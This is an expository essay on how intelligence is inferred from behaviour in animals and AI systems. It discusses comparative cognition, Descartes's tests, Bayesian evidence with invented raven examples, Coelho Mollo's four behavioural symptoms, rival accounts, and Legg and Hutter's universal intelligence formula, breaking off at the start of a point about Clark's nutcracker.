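# Behaviour as Evidence of Intelligence in Animals and Artificial Systems

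## Inferring intelligence from what a system does

Observers infer intelligence from behaviour. They watch a crow crack a nut, or read a program's answer to a question, and infer an ability that would explain what they saw. People judge one another's intelligence in the same way, but they can also draw on the fact that other people have the same kind of brain and a similar upbringing. They share much less with an octopus or a program, so they have to rely more on the behaviour itself.

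Ancestry can fill part of the gap. Humans and chimpanzees both use tools, and since the two species shared an ancestor 6 to 8 million years ago, they may well have inherited the underlying abilities from it. This reasoning is weaker for more distantly related species. The cuttlefish and vertebrate lineages split more than 550 million years ago, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*. Programs share no ancestor with animals, so the reasoning does not apply to them. However, engineers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, while nobody can examine a brain that completely. Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the science of working out from those numbers how a network does a task is "still in its infancy". Such work also usually starts from something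 the network did.

Behaviour is the evidence that all candidates for intelligence have in common, and it is fairly easy to observe. It is harder to decide which kinds of behaviour indicate intelligence. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022) proposes a short list, which he calls a "behavioural symptomatology". Like symptoms of an illness, these behaviours are evidence of intelligence, but they are not intelligence itself and do not guarantee it.

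Comparative psychology, the study of behaviour and mental capacities across species, is the discipline with the longest practice in inferring intelligence from behaviour. Its modern branch is often called comparative cognition. The field has its roots in the work of Charles Darwin, who held that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. George Romanes then gathered anecdotes of clever animals, and Edward Thorndike turned to experiments with cats in puzzle boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), researchers mostly avoid ranking species by intelligence and ask narrower questions, such as whether an animal has a mental map, has a concept of number, or can plan. They ask these questions about honeybees and spiders as readily as about chimpanzees.

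AI researchers have begun to borrow these methods. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) explain why in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*. A test designed for humans can make a non-human subject appear to have an ability it lacks, or fail to reveal one it has.

### Behaviour, ability and process

Crows drop nuts onto roads and come back for the kernels. Anyone with a camera can record this behaviour, and people who disagree about crows' minds can still agree on what the crows did.

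The ability is what someone infers from the behaviour, in this case that crows can use passing cars as nutcrackers. Such a claim goes beyond any recording, because it covers what the crow would do on other roads, with other nuts, or on a day without traffic. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) describe abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", or standing tendencies that can appear in more than one way.

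The process is whatever happens inside the crow that leads it to drop nuts on the road. The crow may have learned that cars open nuts. Or it may be using the road simply as a hard surface, since crows may have dropped nuts from a height for many generations before there were cars. A researcher can start to separate these explanations by comparing how often crows drop nuts when a car is approaching and when the road is empty, while allowing for the time of day, the season and the distance to the nearest nut tree, which might also affect the rate. Even if cars clearly make a difference, the crow might have discovered the trick by accident and repeated it, or it might understand something about what a heavy wheel does to a shell.

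A system can have abilities that its behaviour doesn't show, or behave as if it had abilities that it lacks. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) mentions an example of each. People around a woman with locked-in syndrome, a condition that leaves a person awake but almost completely paralysed, assumed that she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. In the other example, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program in 2003 that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. A good score is decent evidence of broad ability in a person, because people who lack the ability rarely get one, but a program can get one using a few routines written for the tests.

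Different processes can also produce the same behaviour; a child and a pocket calculator both give the right answer to a sum. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) therefore treats successful output as only one component of the evidence for a mental ability. When Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge machines by whether their answers could pass for those of a thinking being, he also chose what sort of evidence would count. Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that AI researchers have neglected questions about process ever since. This criticism seems right about anyone who relies only on a test score. It has less force against behavioural evidence in general, because an experimenter can look for a situation in which two processes would lead to different behaviour, as with the crows and the empty road.

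### Innate behaviour, learning and AI systems

A few kinds of process are common candidates for explaining what a system does. One is innate behaviour, which an animal shows without learning it because natural selection has shaped the species that way. A dog, for example, salivates at the taste of food without training.

In associative learning, a system links stimuli, actions and outcomes that it has experienced together. The two common forms are classical and operant conditioning. In classical conditioning, one stimulus comes to produce a response that another already produced. If a bell regularly sounds as food arrives, for example, a dog comes to salivate at the bell. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an action make it more or less frequent. A cat shut in a puzzle box tries many actions and opens the box by accident. Over repeated trials, it uses the successful actions more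 often and the others less, until it gets out quickly.

An AI system, in the broad sense used here, is a computer program (or a machine that runs one) that does things people would use their minds to do. Two types matter most here. A reinforcement-learning agent observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. It resembles the cat for a historical reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the original tools of reinforcement learning to research on animal learning. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure corrects its internal numbers according to how far off each prediction was. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, often with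 reinforcement learning.

These labels describe where a behaviour came from, and one behaviour can have several of these origins at once. The labels alone do not establish whether the behaviour is intelligent.

### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes gave an early statement of the idea that behaviour can reveal a mind. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), he imagined machines that looked like human beings and imitated human actions as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests that would still distinguish them from real people. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* calls these the Language Test and the Action Test.

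Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, even ones that suited what someone did to it. It might ask what you want if you touch it in one place, and cry out that you are hurting it if you touch it in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in enough different ways to reply to whatever anyone might say in its presence, as even the dullest human being can.

The test of action is similar. A machine might do many things as well as a person, or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and without understanding. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument", available on every occasion, whereas a mechanical part serves only the action for which it was arranged. A machine that could cope with everything in life would therefore need a separate arrangement for each situation, and Descartes thought it "morally impossible",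 meaning impossible in practice, for any machine to contain so many.

Descartes then applied both tests to animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, but they do not speak in a way that shows they understand what they are saying. He argued that a lack of suitable organs cannot explain this, since people born deaf and mute invent their own signs. The action test faced an obvious difficulty because some animals do certain things better than any human. Descartes replied that if this proved an animal had a mind, the animal would have more reason than any of us and should outdo us in everything, yet it shows no skill at many other actions. He concluded that the one skill must come from the way nature has arranged the animal's organs, just as a clock made of wheels and weights keeps time more accurately than a person can.

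One outstanding performance is weak evidence of reason, because a narrow mechanism such as a clock can produce it. Descartes's further conclusion that animals have no reason at all depends on his premise that reason, where it exists, works for every kind of task. If mental abilities come in degrees, as Darwin thought, or serve some purposes and not others, then an animal with a real but limited ability would also excel at some tasks and fail at the rest.

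Descartes was wrong to predict that no machine could reply aptly to whatever people say to it. LLMs now give apt replies to nearly anything people type. His mistake was to assume that a machine would need a separate part for each reply, whereas a trained network uses one set of numbers to produce an enormous variety of replies. It does not follow that LLMs have reason in Descartes's sense, because his test relied on the assumption that nothing without reason could pass it, and that assumption now needs an argument.

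### How much a behaviour counts as evidence

Medicine has a standard measure of how much a test result counts, and it carries over well. The likelihood ratio, as Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define it, is the number of times more likely a result is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. For a behaviour and an ability it becomes

P(behaviour | ability) / P(behaviour | no ability)

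The likelihood ratio is the probability that a system with the ability would behave in this way, divided by the probability that a system without it would. A ratio of 1 means that the behaviour is no evidence either way. To calculate how probable it is that the system has the ability, one also needs a prior, which is the probability one gave it before seeing the behaviour. The odds after seeing the behaviour equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

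This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher lets a raven watch while she puts food under one of twenty identical cups. She takes the bird away for an hour, then lets it turn over one cup. Her prior probability that this raven can remember a location for an hour is 0.2. Ravens that can remember sometimes get distracted, so they pick the right cup 80 per cent of the time. Of the ravens that cannot remember, half follow the smell of the food and pick the right cup 75 per cent of the time, and the other half guess and pick it 5 per cent of the time. The overall success rate for ravens that cannot remember is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.4.

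The raven picks the right cup, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4, or 2. Of a hundred such birds, 20 would have the memory and 16 of those would succeed; 80 would lack it and 32 of those would succeed. Since 16 of the 48 successful birds have the memory, success raises the probability that the raven has it from 0.2 to one third, so the raven still probably lacks it.

Now suppose the researcher had used airtight cups. This is a control experiment, which removes one possible cause of a behaviour to see whether the behaviour persists. The birds can no longer use smell, so all 80 without the memory have to guess, and only 4 of them succeed. Of the 20 successful birds, 16 have the memory, so the probability that the raven has it is 0.8, although it did exactly the same thing in both versions.

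| Invented test | Success rate with the ability | Success rate without it | Likelihood ratio of success | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cups | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Airtight cups | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Failing the test lowers the probability that a bird has the ability, but not to zero, because a fifth of the birds that have it also fail. Psychologists distinguish competence, the ability a system has, from performance, what it does on a given test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs but fails a test of this only because she misunderstands the wording of the question.

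The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Someone who started with a prior of 0.02 would reach only about 0.25 after a success with airtight cups, so two people can accept the same experiment and still disagree about the bird. Repeating the open-cup test would do little to resolve their disagreement, since a raven that finds food by smell today will probably do so again tomorrow. The airtight cups help only if they don't also make able birds less likely to succeed. If the lids frightened those birds, the numerator of the likelihood ratio would fall along with the denominator.

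Descartes's arguments fit this scheme well. He thought the probability that something without reason could hold an open-ended conversation was practically zero, which would make the likelihood ratio enormous. By contrast, we would expect a mindless clock to keep good time.

Doctors can often check a test against something more reliable, such as a biopsy, and count how many healthy patients test positive. Researchers can't do the same with ravens or language models, because they have no group known to lack the ability in question. They have to estimate how often a system without the ability would pass by thinking of other ways it might succeed, and the estimate will be too low if they miss one. For example, a raven might use smell, or the test question and its answer might already have been in an LLM's training text, which Mitchell reports happens "rather frequently".

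## Four behavioural symptoms and the argument for them

Coelho Mollo drew up his list because researchers in different sciences mean such different things by "intelligence". Psychologists mostly measure it in humans, often with tests of language and mathematics, and they disagree about what the tests measure. AI researchers tend to take human intelligence as the benchmark without spelling out what they mean by it, and people who study animals rank species by intelligence without clear standards. Coelho Mollo admits that he is tempted to drop the word from science altogether. Instead he looks for one notion that all these fields could share, and he is willing to go against ordinary intuitions to get it. He sets five requirements for it:

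- Species-neutrality: the notion should not favour one species from the start. If understanding sentences were the standard, an octopus would fail before anyone had watched it.
- Origin-neutrality: it should not favour evolved systems over designed ones, or the reverse.
- Multiple realisability: it should leave open which mechanisms produce intelligence. This covers the physical material, such as neurons or chips, and also the more abstract organisation of a system's internal functions.
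- Epistemic distinctiveness: it should add something to scientific explanations that "cognition" and "rationality" do not already provide.
- Responsiveness to scientific practice: it should refine the way scientists already use the word.

To meet the last requirement, Coelho Mollo turned to existing definitions, many of which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected in 2007. No single definition has won general acceptance, but a large number of them mention at least one of the same four features, and often several. He rewrites these features as descriptions of behaviour. An intelligent system, on his account, is one whose behaviour is often enough

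- general, meaning appropriate in a variety of different circumstances;
- flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are changed, new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, meaning appropriate in light of goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in light of the system's past dealings with the world.

A fox that finds food in woods, gardens and rubbish bins shows some generality. It shows flexibility if it finds another way into a garden after someone blocks the hole under the fence. Its digging is plausibly goal-directed if it digs when hungry and stops once it has eaten. It behaves adaptively if it avoids a garden where a dog once chased it.

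These features overlap. When the fox gets past the blocked fence, it also adds to the range of circumstances it can handle, so the same episode is evidence of both flexibility and generality. Coelho Mollo treats the four as a cluster of concepts that can be defined in terms of one another, with goal-directedness the most basic and least specific. Because they overlap, they provide weaker evidence together than four independent features would. Two independent observations that each have a likelihood ratio of 4 have a combined ratio of 16, but if one nearly always accompanies the other, the combined ratio is hardly more than 4.

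### Symptom, criterion and definition

Ludwig Wittgenstein explained the difference between a criterion and a symptom with a medical example. Suppose medical science defines "angina" as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says a man has angina because she found the bacillus in his blood is giving the criterion, which settles what the word applies to. If she says it because his throat is inflamed, she is giving a symptom. Doctors have learned from experience that inflamed throats tend to go with the bacillus, but a man can have one without the other. Hertzberg notes in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* that people who ask "What makes you think so?" typically want a symptom rather than a criterion.

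Coelho Mollo does not cite Wittgenstein, but his proposal fits the distinction. He says it is neither "definitional nor criterial". A definition would give conditions that all and only intelligent systems meet, and he doubts that such conditions exist for most interesting scientific concepts. He offers an operational characterisation, a working description used to recognise something in practice, which may fail in unusual cases. He expects it to fail for contrived systems such as the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine, which stores a sensible reply to every possible input. It also fails for people who cannot behave at all because of paralysis. For them, he would consider whether they belong to a kind that typically behaves intelligently, and whether they still have dispositions they cannot exercise.

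The comparison with medicine is incomplete because researchers have no separate check for intelligence like the blood test for the bacillus. One possible reply is that symptoms can be useful before such a test exists. Physicians recognised consumption by its cough, fever and wasting long before Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, and they used those symptoms to decide which patients to study. Researchers could likewise use the four features to choose systems whose inner workings they then try to explain.

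But researchers might find that these systems have little in common internally. Coelho Mollo allows for this, since he does not assume that intelligence is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not people recognise it. "Intelligent" might then be only a convenient label for systems that behave in these ways, and it would be odd to call the behaviour evidence of anything further. The label could still be useful for sorting animals and machines, but it would give weaker grounds for predicting how one of them will behave in a new situation.

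### The argument and its premises

The argument for the proposal goes roughly like this:

1. The sciences that study intelligence need a shared notion of it, and a good one would meet the five requirements.
2. Species-neutrality, origin-neutrality and multiple realisability exclude any account that favours particular species, origins or mechanisms. A purely behavioural account favours none of them.
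3. Researchers in these sciences already treat generality, flexibility, goal-directedness and adaptivity as central.
4. A notion built from these features differs from both cognition and rationality.
5. So researchers should use the four features as their working description of intelligence.

The need for a shared notion of intelligence is the hardest premise to check by reasoning alone. Comparative psychologists already make progress on narrower questions, and they could continue without agreeing on what intelligence is. Coelho Mollo replies that a shared notion would help the fields learn from one another. That seems plausible, but it depends on what researchers manage to do with it.

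An account of intelligence doesn't seem to have to be purely behavioural to meet the neutrality requirements. Suppose someone proposed that a system is intelligent if it builds an internal model of its surroundings and uses the model to choose actions. This proposal doesn't mention a species or an origin, and both brains and chips could satisfy it. Coelho Mollo himself characterises cognition by internal processes and still applies the notion to both biological and artificial systems. The internal-model proposal does favour one abstract organisation over others, so it conflicts with multiple realisability in the broad sense. However, he says that researchers could drop that part of the requirement if they discovered that a single organisation was both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. His point is that nobody should assume this at the outset, which is a good reason to begin with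 behaviour. If researchers define intelligence by one mechanism, they can't discover that a different mechanism also produces it.

A behavioural account can also fail to be neutral in practice. An experimenter who tests flexibility with levers and touchscreens will probably find more of it in animals with hands and good eyesight.

Origin-neutrality rules out some arguments against intelligence in LLMs but not others. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two strategies for denying that LLMs have mental states. The "robustness strategy" emphasises their failures to generalise, and the "etiological strategy" appeals to their causal history. Anyone who accepts the four symptoms can still argue from failures to generalise, since such failures are a lack of generality. They cannot say that an LLM lacks intelligence just because engineers made it by training a network on text. But its history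 still affects how much a particular answer counts as evidence, for instance when the question was in the training text.

The agreement among definitions is evidence of how researchers use the word, but weaker evidence that the four features indicate a common ability, especially since a definition can add to the agreement by mentioning just one of them. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) quotes Legg and Hutter's summary of the definitions they collected, which describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That covers goal-directedness and generality but does not mention learning. Many definitions also come from people who were thinking mainly of humans, so relying on them could bring back the bias that species-neutrality is supposed to remove. The four features largely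 avoid this problem, since an animal needs neither language nor hands to show them. The efficiency of the nervous system, a less common suggestion that Coelho Mollo leaves out, would have ruled out most machines.

### What counts as appropriate, and how often

The word "appropriate" appears in all four descriptions, and someone has to judge what is appropriate. Coelho Mollo holds that the answer depends on the system's own needs and goals, what its body allows it to do, and its environment. This gives observers a rough standard for wild animals, because an animal that fails to find food or avoid predators soon dies.

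The standard is less clear for machines. When an LLM declines to explain how to pick a lock, the user may think the reply inappropriate while the developer thinks it right, and it is unclear whether the LLM has any goal of its own by which to judge the reply. Observers may also choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. If a robot drives into a wall, someone could say that it wanted to test the wall. Coelho Mollo's account mentions only goals that a system "plausibly" has, and "plausibly" must be read strictly enough to exclude such excuses. Observers therefore need evidence about the goal besides the behaviour they are judging, such as what the robot does when someone moves the wall.

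Whether a system behaves appropriately "often enough" depends on how its circumstances are counted, and people who agree about what it did can count them differently. In an invented example, a robot vacuum cleaner copes with 27 of the 30 homes in which its makers try it. If each home is a different circumstance, it behaves appropriately in 90 per cent of them. A sceptic might count the 30 homes as one circumstance (indoor floors) and then try the robot on a lawn, a beach and a staircase, where it fails. By this count, it copes with one circumstance out of four.

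Coelho Mollo makes such a choice when he says that a system that only recognises objects, in however many scenes, lacks the generality he means. He accepts that nobody can settle such matters precisely or in advance, and he would decide case by case whether calling a system intelligent is reasonable and informative. Within a single study, researchers can be stricter by deciding before testing which differences will count, and by choosing ones that would rule out a simpler explanation, as the airtight cups ruled out smell.

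The frequency requirement mainly guards against luck. Coelho Mollo excludes behaviours that a system shows only once or a few times if coincidence explains them better. A single success can still be strong evidence if luck is a poor explanation. A monkey that enters the right six-digit code on its first attempt almost certainly did not guess it, though it may have watched someone else enter it.

### Where intelligence begins

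Generality and flexibility come in degrees, so one could draw the boundary of intelligence in different places or not at all. On what Coelho Mollo calls the conservative view, there is a vague threshold below which behaviour is too narrow or too rigid to be a symptom of intelligence. On the liberal view, there is no threshold, and most or all living things and artificial systems are intelligent, though most of them only slightly. He suspects the liberal view will appeal to researchers who look for intelligence in bacteria, fungi and plants. He prefers the conservative view because of how he separates intelligence from cognition.

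Coelho Mollo uses "cognition" broadly, to include processes such as perception, memory, habit and innate reaction as well as reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what makes a process cognitive. Many think it must involve computing with internal representations, states inside a system that stand for things outside it, such as food or a predator. Others think the processes by which a living thing maintains and organises itself are cognitive, so on their view even bacteria have cognition. On either view, cognition can be quite inflexible. For example, people who know that the two lines in an optical illusion are equally long still see one as longer.

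Coelho Mollo argues against the liberal view that calling a bacterium slightly intelligent adds little to calling it cognitive. He thinks liberals who introduce further distinctions to separate bacteria from crows end up with the conservative view in different words. He does not rule out intelligent plants or bacteria in advance, but they would have to show the four features often enough.

The objection is fairly convincing for bacteria, if self-maintenance is enough for cognition, but less so for machines. Coelho Mollo thinks that Deep Blue, the chess computer, is plausibly not cognitive on either view of cognition, because the meaning of its internal states comes from its programmers and it does nothing to maintain itself. So when a liberal calls Deep Blue slightly intelligent, "intelligent" is not redundant with "cognitive". The two views of intelligence may differ little in practice.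 A researcher counting the kinds of problem a crow can solve gets the same number on both, and the disagreement is about where on the scale "intelligent" starts to apply.

Rationality is a more demanding notion than cognition. For philosophers and psychologists, it usually involves deliberation and reasoning in forming beliefs. Economists and evolutionary biologists define it by the results of behaviour, such as how close it comes to maximising reward or reproductive success. Coelho Mollo takes this contrast from the biologist Alex Kacelnik and places intelligence "somewhere in between" cognition and rationality.

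However, they are not neatly nested. Deep Blue chooses excellent chess moves but can do nothing else, so he treats it as rational within that narrow domain but not intelligent. He also allows that a machine might show all four features without maintaining itself as living things do. If cognition requires self-maintenance, that machine would be intelligent without being cognitive.

### Learning as the criterion

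In her chapter of Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015), the philosopher Ellen Fridland argues that learning is the criterion of intelligence. She develops a 1969 remark by Daniel Dennett, who linked the intelligent storage of information to learning from experience in a way that makes behaviour more prudent. Her definition of learning requires both flexibility and success, so change alone does not count as learning.

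Fridland's list of features that people associate with intelligence differs from Coelho Mollo's. It consists of flexibility, transferability, manipulability and appropriateness. She argues that each is related to intelligence only to the extent that it satisfies one of the two requirements for learning. In Wittgenstein's terms, learning corresponds to the bacillus, and the other features are at best symptoms. Coelho Mollo leaves the question open, though he doubts that any of his own four features is more central than the rest.

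Two delivery robots could behave identically today in snow, in crowds and on unfamiliar streets, even though one learned to do so through a year of mistakes and the other follows fixed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Coelho Mollo would probably consider the hand-written robot a borderline case, because it shows generality, flexibility and goal-directedness but no adaptivity. Fridland would say it is not intelligent, because it does not learn.

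An observer could not tell the robots apart by watching them for a day. As *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out, engineers can build into a computer many capabilities that humans have to learn, so checking what a computer can do at one moment usually won't show whether it learned that ability. The observer would have to follow both robots for months, or give them a new problem repeatedly and see which one improves.

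Fridland does not intend her criterion to be an intellectual one. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Intelligence*, which describes her 2018–2020 project, says that intelligence often consists of automatic and fluent processes, which adult humans share with animals, small children and even artificial and social systems. A system that learned a great deal and then stopped is a harder case for her. Developers may freeze an LLM's internal numbers after training, although the LLM can still pick up a new rule from examples within a conversation. Whether this is learning in her sense depends on how long an improvement has to last, and the answer isn't obvious for a system that forgets everything overnight.

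### Accurate prediction

Poth and colleagues start from biology and understand intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, in which an organism maintains itself in a changing environment by predicting what will happen and acting on the predictions. They draw on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly compares incoming signals with its predictions and works to reduce the difference, either by revising a prediction or by acting on the world until the prediction comes true. For example, a mammal that is colder than its body's set temperature can shiver or walk into the sun.

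The predictions have to be accurate, and accuracy has two parts. Trueness is how close the average prediction is to the actual value, and precision is how close repeated predictions are to one another. Suppose a jay has buried a nut 100 centimetres from a tree. If it digs at 80, 100 and 120 centimetres on different occasions, its average is right but its precision is poor. Another jay with a nut at the same distance digs at 119, 120 and 121 centimetres. Its digging is precise, but it never finds the nut because its average is 20 centimetres too far from the tree.

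Organisms also need to apply a prediction to a new situation and fill in the details there, which Poth and colleagues call "re-concretisation". They suggest that a trained ballet dancer can learn salsa quickly by drawing on a bodily sense of balance and timing.

Poth and colleagues would therefore count some evidence that Coelho Mollo's account leaves out. A rat in a Y-shaped maze explores both arms at first. Later it often pauses at the fork, and recordings from its hippocampus show cells becoming active as if the rat were already moving down an arm. Poth and colleagues interpret this as mental simulation, which saves the energy of running down the wrong arm. On the four-symptom account, only the rat's behaviour makes it a candidate for intelligence, and the recordings help to explain how it produces that behaviour.

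The accounts also differ over specialists. Poth and colleagues suggest that accurate prediction is easier in a narrower niche, and that generalisation tends to reduce precision. One of their examples is the tick, which drops from its plant when it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off. The tick's prediction is right often enough to feed it, so it has at least part of what they consider important. It does badly on generality and flexibility. Because they also value transfer between contexts, they need not call the tick very intelligent, but they would give it credit for how well its one response suits its surroundings.

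Their standard applies less clearly to machines. They suggest that an artificial system is well adapted if it is likely to persist and to replicate or pass on information. By that measure, a computer virus that copies itself onto millions of machines is very well adapted, although it may predict nothing. They also argue that current AI systems produce an output for each input and are "inert afterwards", so they lack an organism's continuous contact with the world. This was a reasonable description of a chatbot that answers single questions, but it is less accurate for LLM agents that run a program, read the error message, change the code and try again. Such an agent has no body to keep alive, but it receives feedback from its surroundings and corrects its actions.

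### Whether intelligence requires representations

Some philosophers challenge behavioural accounts more directly, because they think that intelligence depends on what happens inside a system. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, criticises research by Microsoft engineers on the intelligence of GPT. The engineers used what he calls "Black-box Interpretability", and he argues that they should have looked at the model's internal activations and weights. *Rethinking intelligence*, a conference abstract from the University of Luxembourg, sets out the reasoning behind this criticism. It argues that an intelligent system must have mental representations that mean something and must use them to cause its behaviour. Studies of inputs and outputs cannot establish either condition, so on this view they give us no reason to think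 that LLMs are intelligent.

*Rethinking intelligence* rejects the requirement for mental representations. Scientists and philosophers disagree about what a mental representation is, and workable definitions of intelligence in psychology, neuroscience and AI do without the concept. It is also unclear whether a representation's meaning causes behaviour. A pattern of activity in a network might represent the position of a chess piece, but it affects the next layer through its numerical values, and it would have the same effect whatever it represented. If meaning never causes behaviour, and intelligence requires that it does, then humans are not intelligent either. Someone could reply that the pattern has those values only because training fitted it to chess positions, so its meaning does help to explain the behaviour. Philosophers of mind have long debated this question, and it seems unwise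 to delay the study of ravens and LLMs until they settle it.

*Rethinking intelligence* instead proposes judging systems by behavioural success, mechanistic complexity and learning conditions. It rates LLMs as less intelligent than humans in some respects, partly because they need vastly more examples than a child does. Coelho Mollo could account for this through adaptivity, since an observer can count how many examples a system needs before its behaviour improves. But he could not accept mechanistic complexity as a separate standard. If two systems learned equally fast and behaved equally well everywhere, it is hard to see why the one with the simpler mechanism should count as less intelligent.

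Coelho Mollo himself thinks that representations may explain some forms of intelligence. Highly general and flexible behaviour plausibly needs stored representations that a system can reuse and combine in new ways, roughly as speakers combine words. Simpler, map-like structures may be enough for navigation. He treats this as a hypothesis about systems that researchers have already picked out by their behaviour, whereas Grzankowski thinks the inner workings bear on whether a system is intelligent at all.

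Looking inside a system is useful on either view. If engineers open a program that answers arithmetic questions and find a stored list of sums, they can expect it to fail on any sum not on the list, and can check by typing in such a sum.

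## Generality and goal-directedness

To say how general a system is, one has to decide which tasks count as different and how much weight to give each. A robot vacuum cleaner that copes with 27 out of 30 homes looks fairly general if the tasks are all homes, but less so if they include cleaning a beach. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, make both decisions with a formula that includes every task a computer could present and gives simpler tasks more weight.

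### Legg and Hutter's measure

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, then sees the coins and gets a reward if it was right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins turn out to be biased, an agent that learns will change its guess.

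They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history.
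- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
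- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

E contains infinitely many environments, so equal weights would not work. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will sometimes be wrong, but it scores better on average under these weights.

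Suppose only three environments exist, with K values of 2, 3 and 5, and therefore weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.03125. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the other two scores 0.25. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three scores 0.6 × 0.40625, or about 0.244, slightly less than the specialist. If the first and third environments swap K values, the specialist's score falls to about 0.031 because its only good environment now has the lowest weight, while the generalist's score doesn't change.

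| K of the three environments | Specialist (rewards 1, 0, 0) | Generalist (rewards 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.031 | 0.244 |

Real specialists tend to resemble the one in the second row. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score very low, because the rules of chess take many bits to describe and Deep Blue can only play chess. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. This learner repeats whatever has worked best nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. The ranking is sensible for a measure of generality, though it would surprise anyone who thinks of chess as a test of intelligence.

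### Why the reference machine matters

A change of reference machine could produce the swap in the example, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Describing chess takes only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for the game, but requires writing out all the rules in a language without one.

Legg and Hutter point out that this dependence has a limit. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it has a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. The same limit holds for every environment, and they expect it to be small for reasonable machines. However, K is an exponent in the formula, so the swap multiplied one weight by eight and divided another by eight even though it changed their K values by only three bits each. A translation program of 100 bits would allow a weight to change by a factor of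 2^100.

So the ranking of two agents can reverse when someone chooses a different reference machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this. They thought the effect would be minor for very capable agents and simple machines, but had found no elegant way to remove it. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that any agent a computer can run will score close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine.

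Some rankings don't depend on the choice of machine. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it scores higher on every machine, because all the weights are positive. The choice matters when each agent does better than the other in some environments, as is usual with real animals and programs. Choosing a machine then means deciding which tasks matter most, a decision the formula seemed to make unnecessary.

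Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore call it a measure or definition rather than a test. In an early attempt at a practical test that they describe, humans and simple reinforcement-learning programs did the same exercises through interfaces suited to each. The humans did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", and suggest that its patterns may have been too simple and its range of environments too limited. They may well be right, but they trusted the test less than their belief that humans are more intelligent than those programs. Until such a test is trusted more than the opinions it is checked against, nobody can use it to correct them.

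### What counts as a domain

Legg and Hutter treat any difference in the rules as a different environment, so chess with one altered rule is a new task. Psychologists and philosophers usually group tasks into larger domains, such as language or navigation, and call an ability general if it works across several of them. Halina uses this distinction in *Kinds of Intelligence* but concedes that it depends on an account of what a domain is, which is "tricky" to provide. Researchers often assume that someone could supply one.

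Halina's example of a narrow system is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. She accepts that AlphaGo was creative within Go, but it could not apply its skill to chess, or even to a non-standard game of Go. It had the kind of single outstanding skill that Descartes refused to count as reason. Its successor, AlphaZero, is harder to classify. One learning program mastered Go, chess and shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game. The learning program was therefore more general than any of the networks it produced. Someone who counts all board games as one domain would still call the learning program narrow.

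Comparing an animal's performance on similar tasks can be a better way to draw these boundaries than intuition. If an animal is outstanding at one task and ordinary at another that differs in only one respect, that difference probably marks a real division between its abilities. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, is an example.

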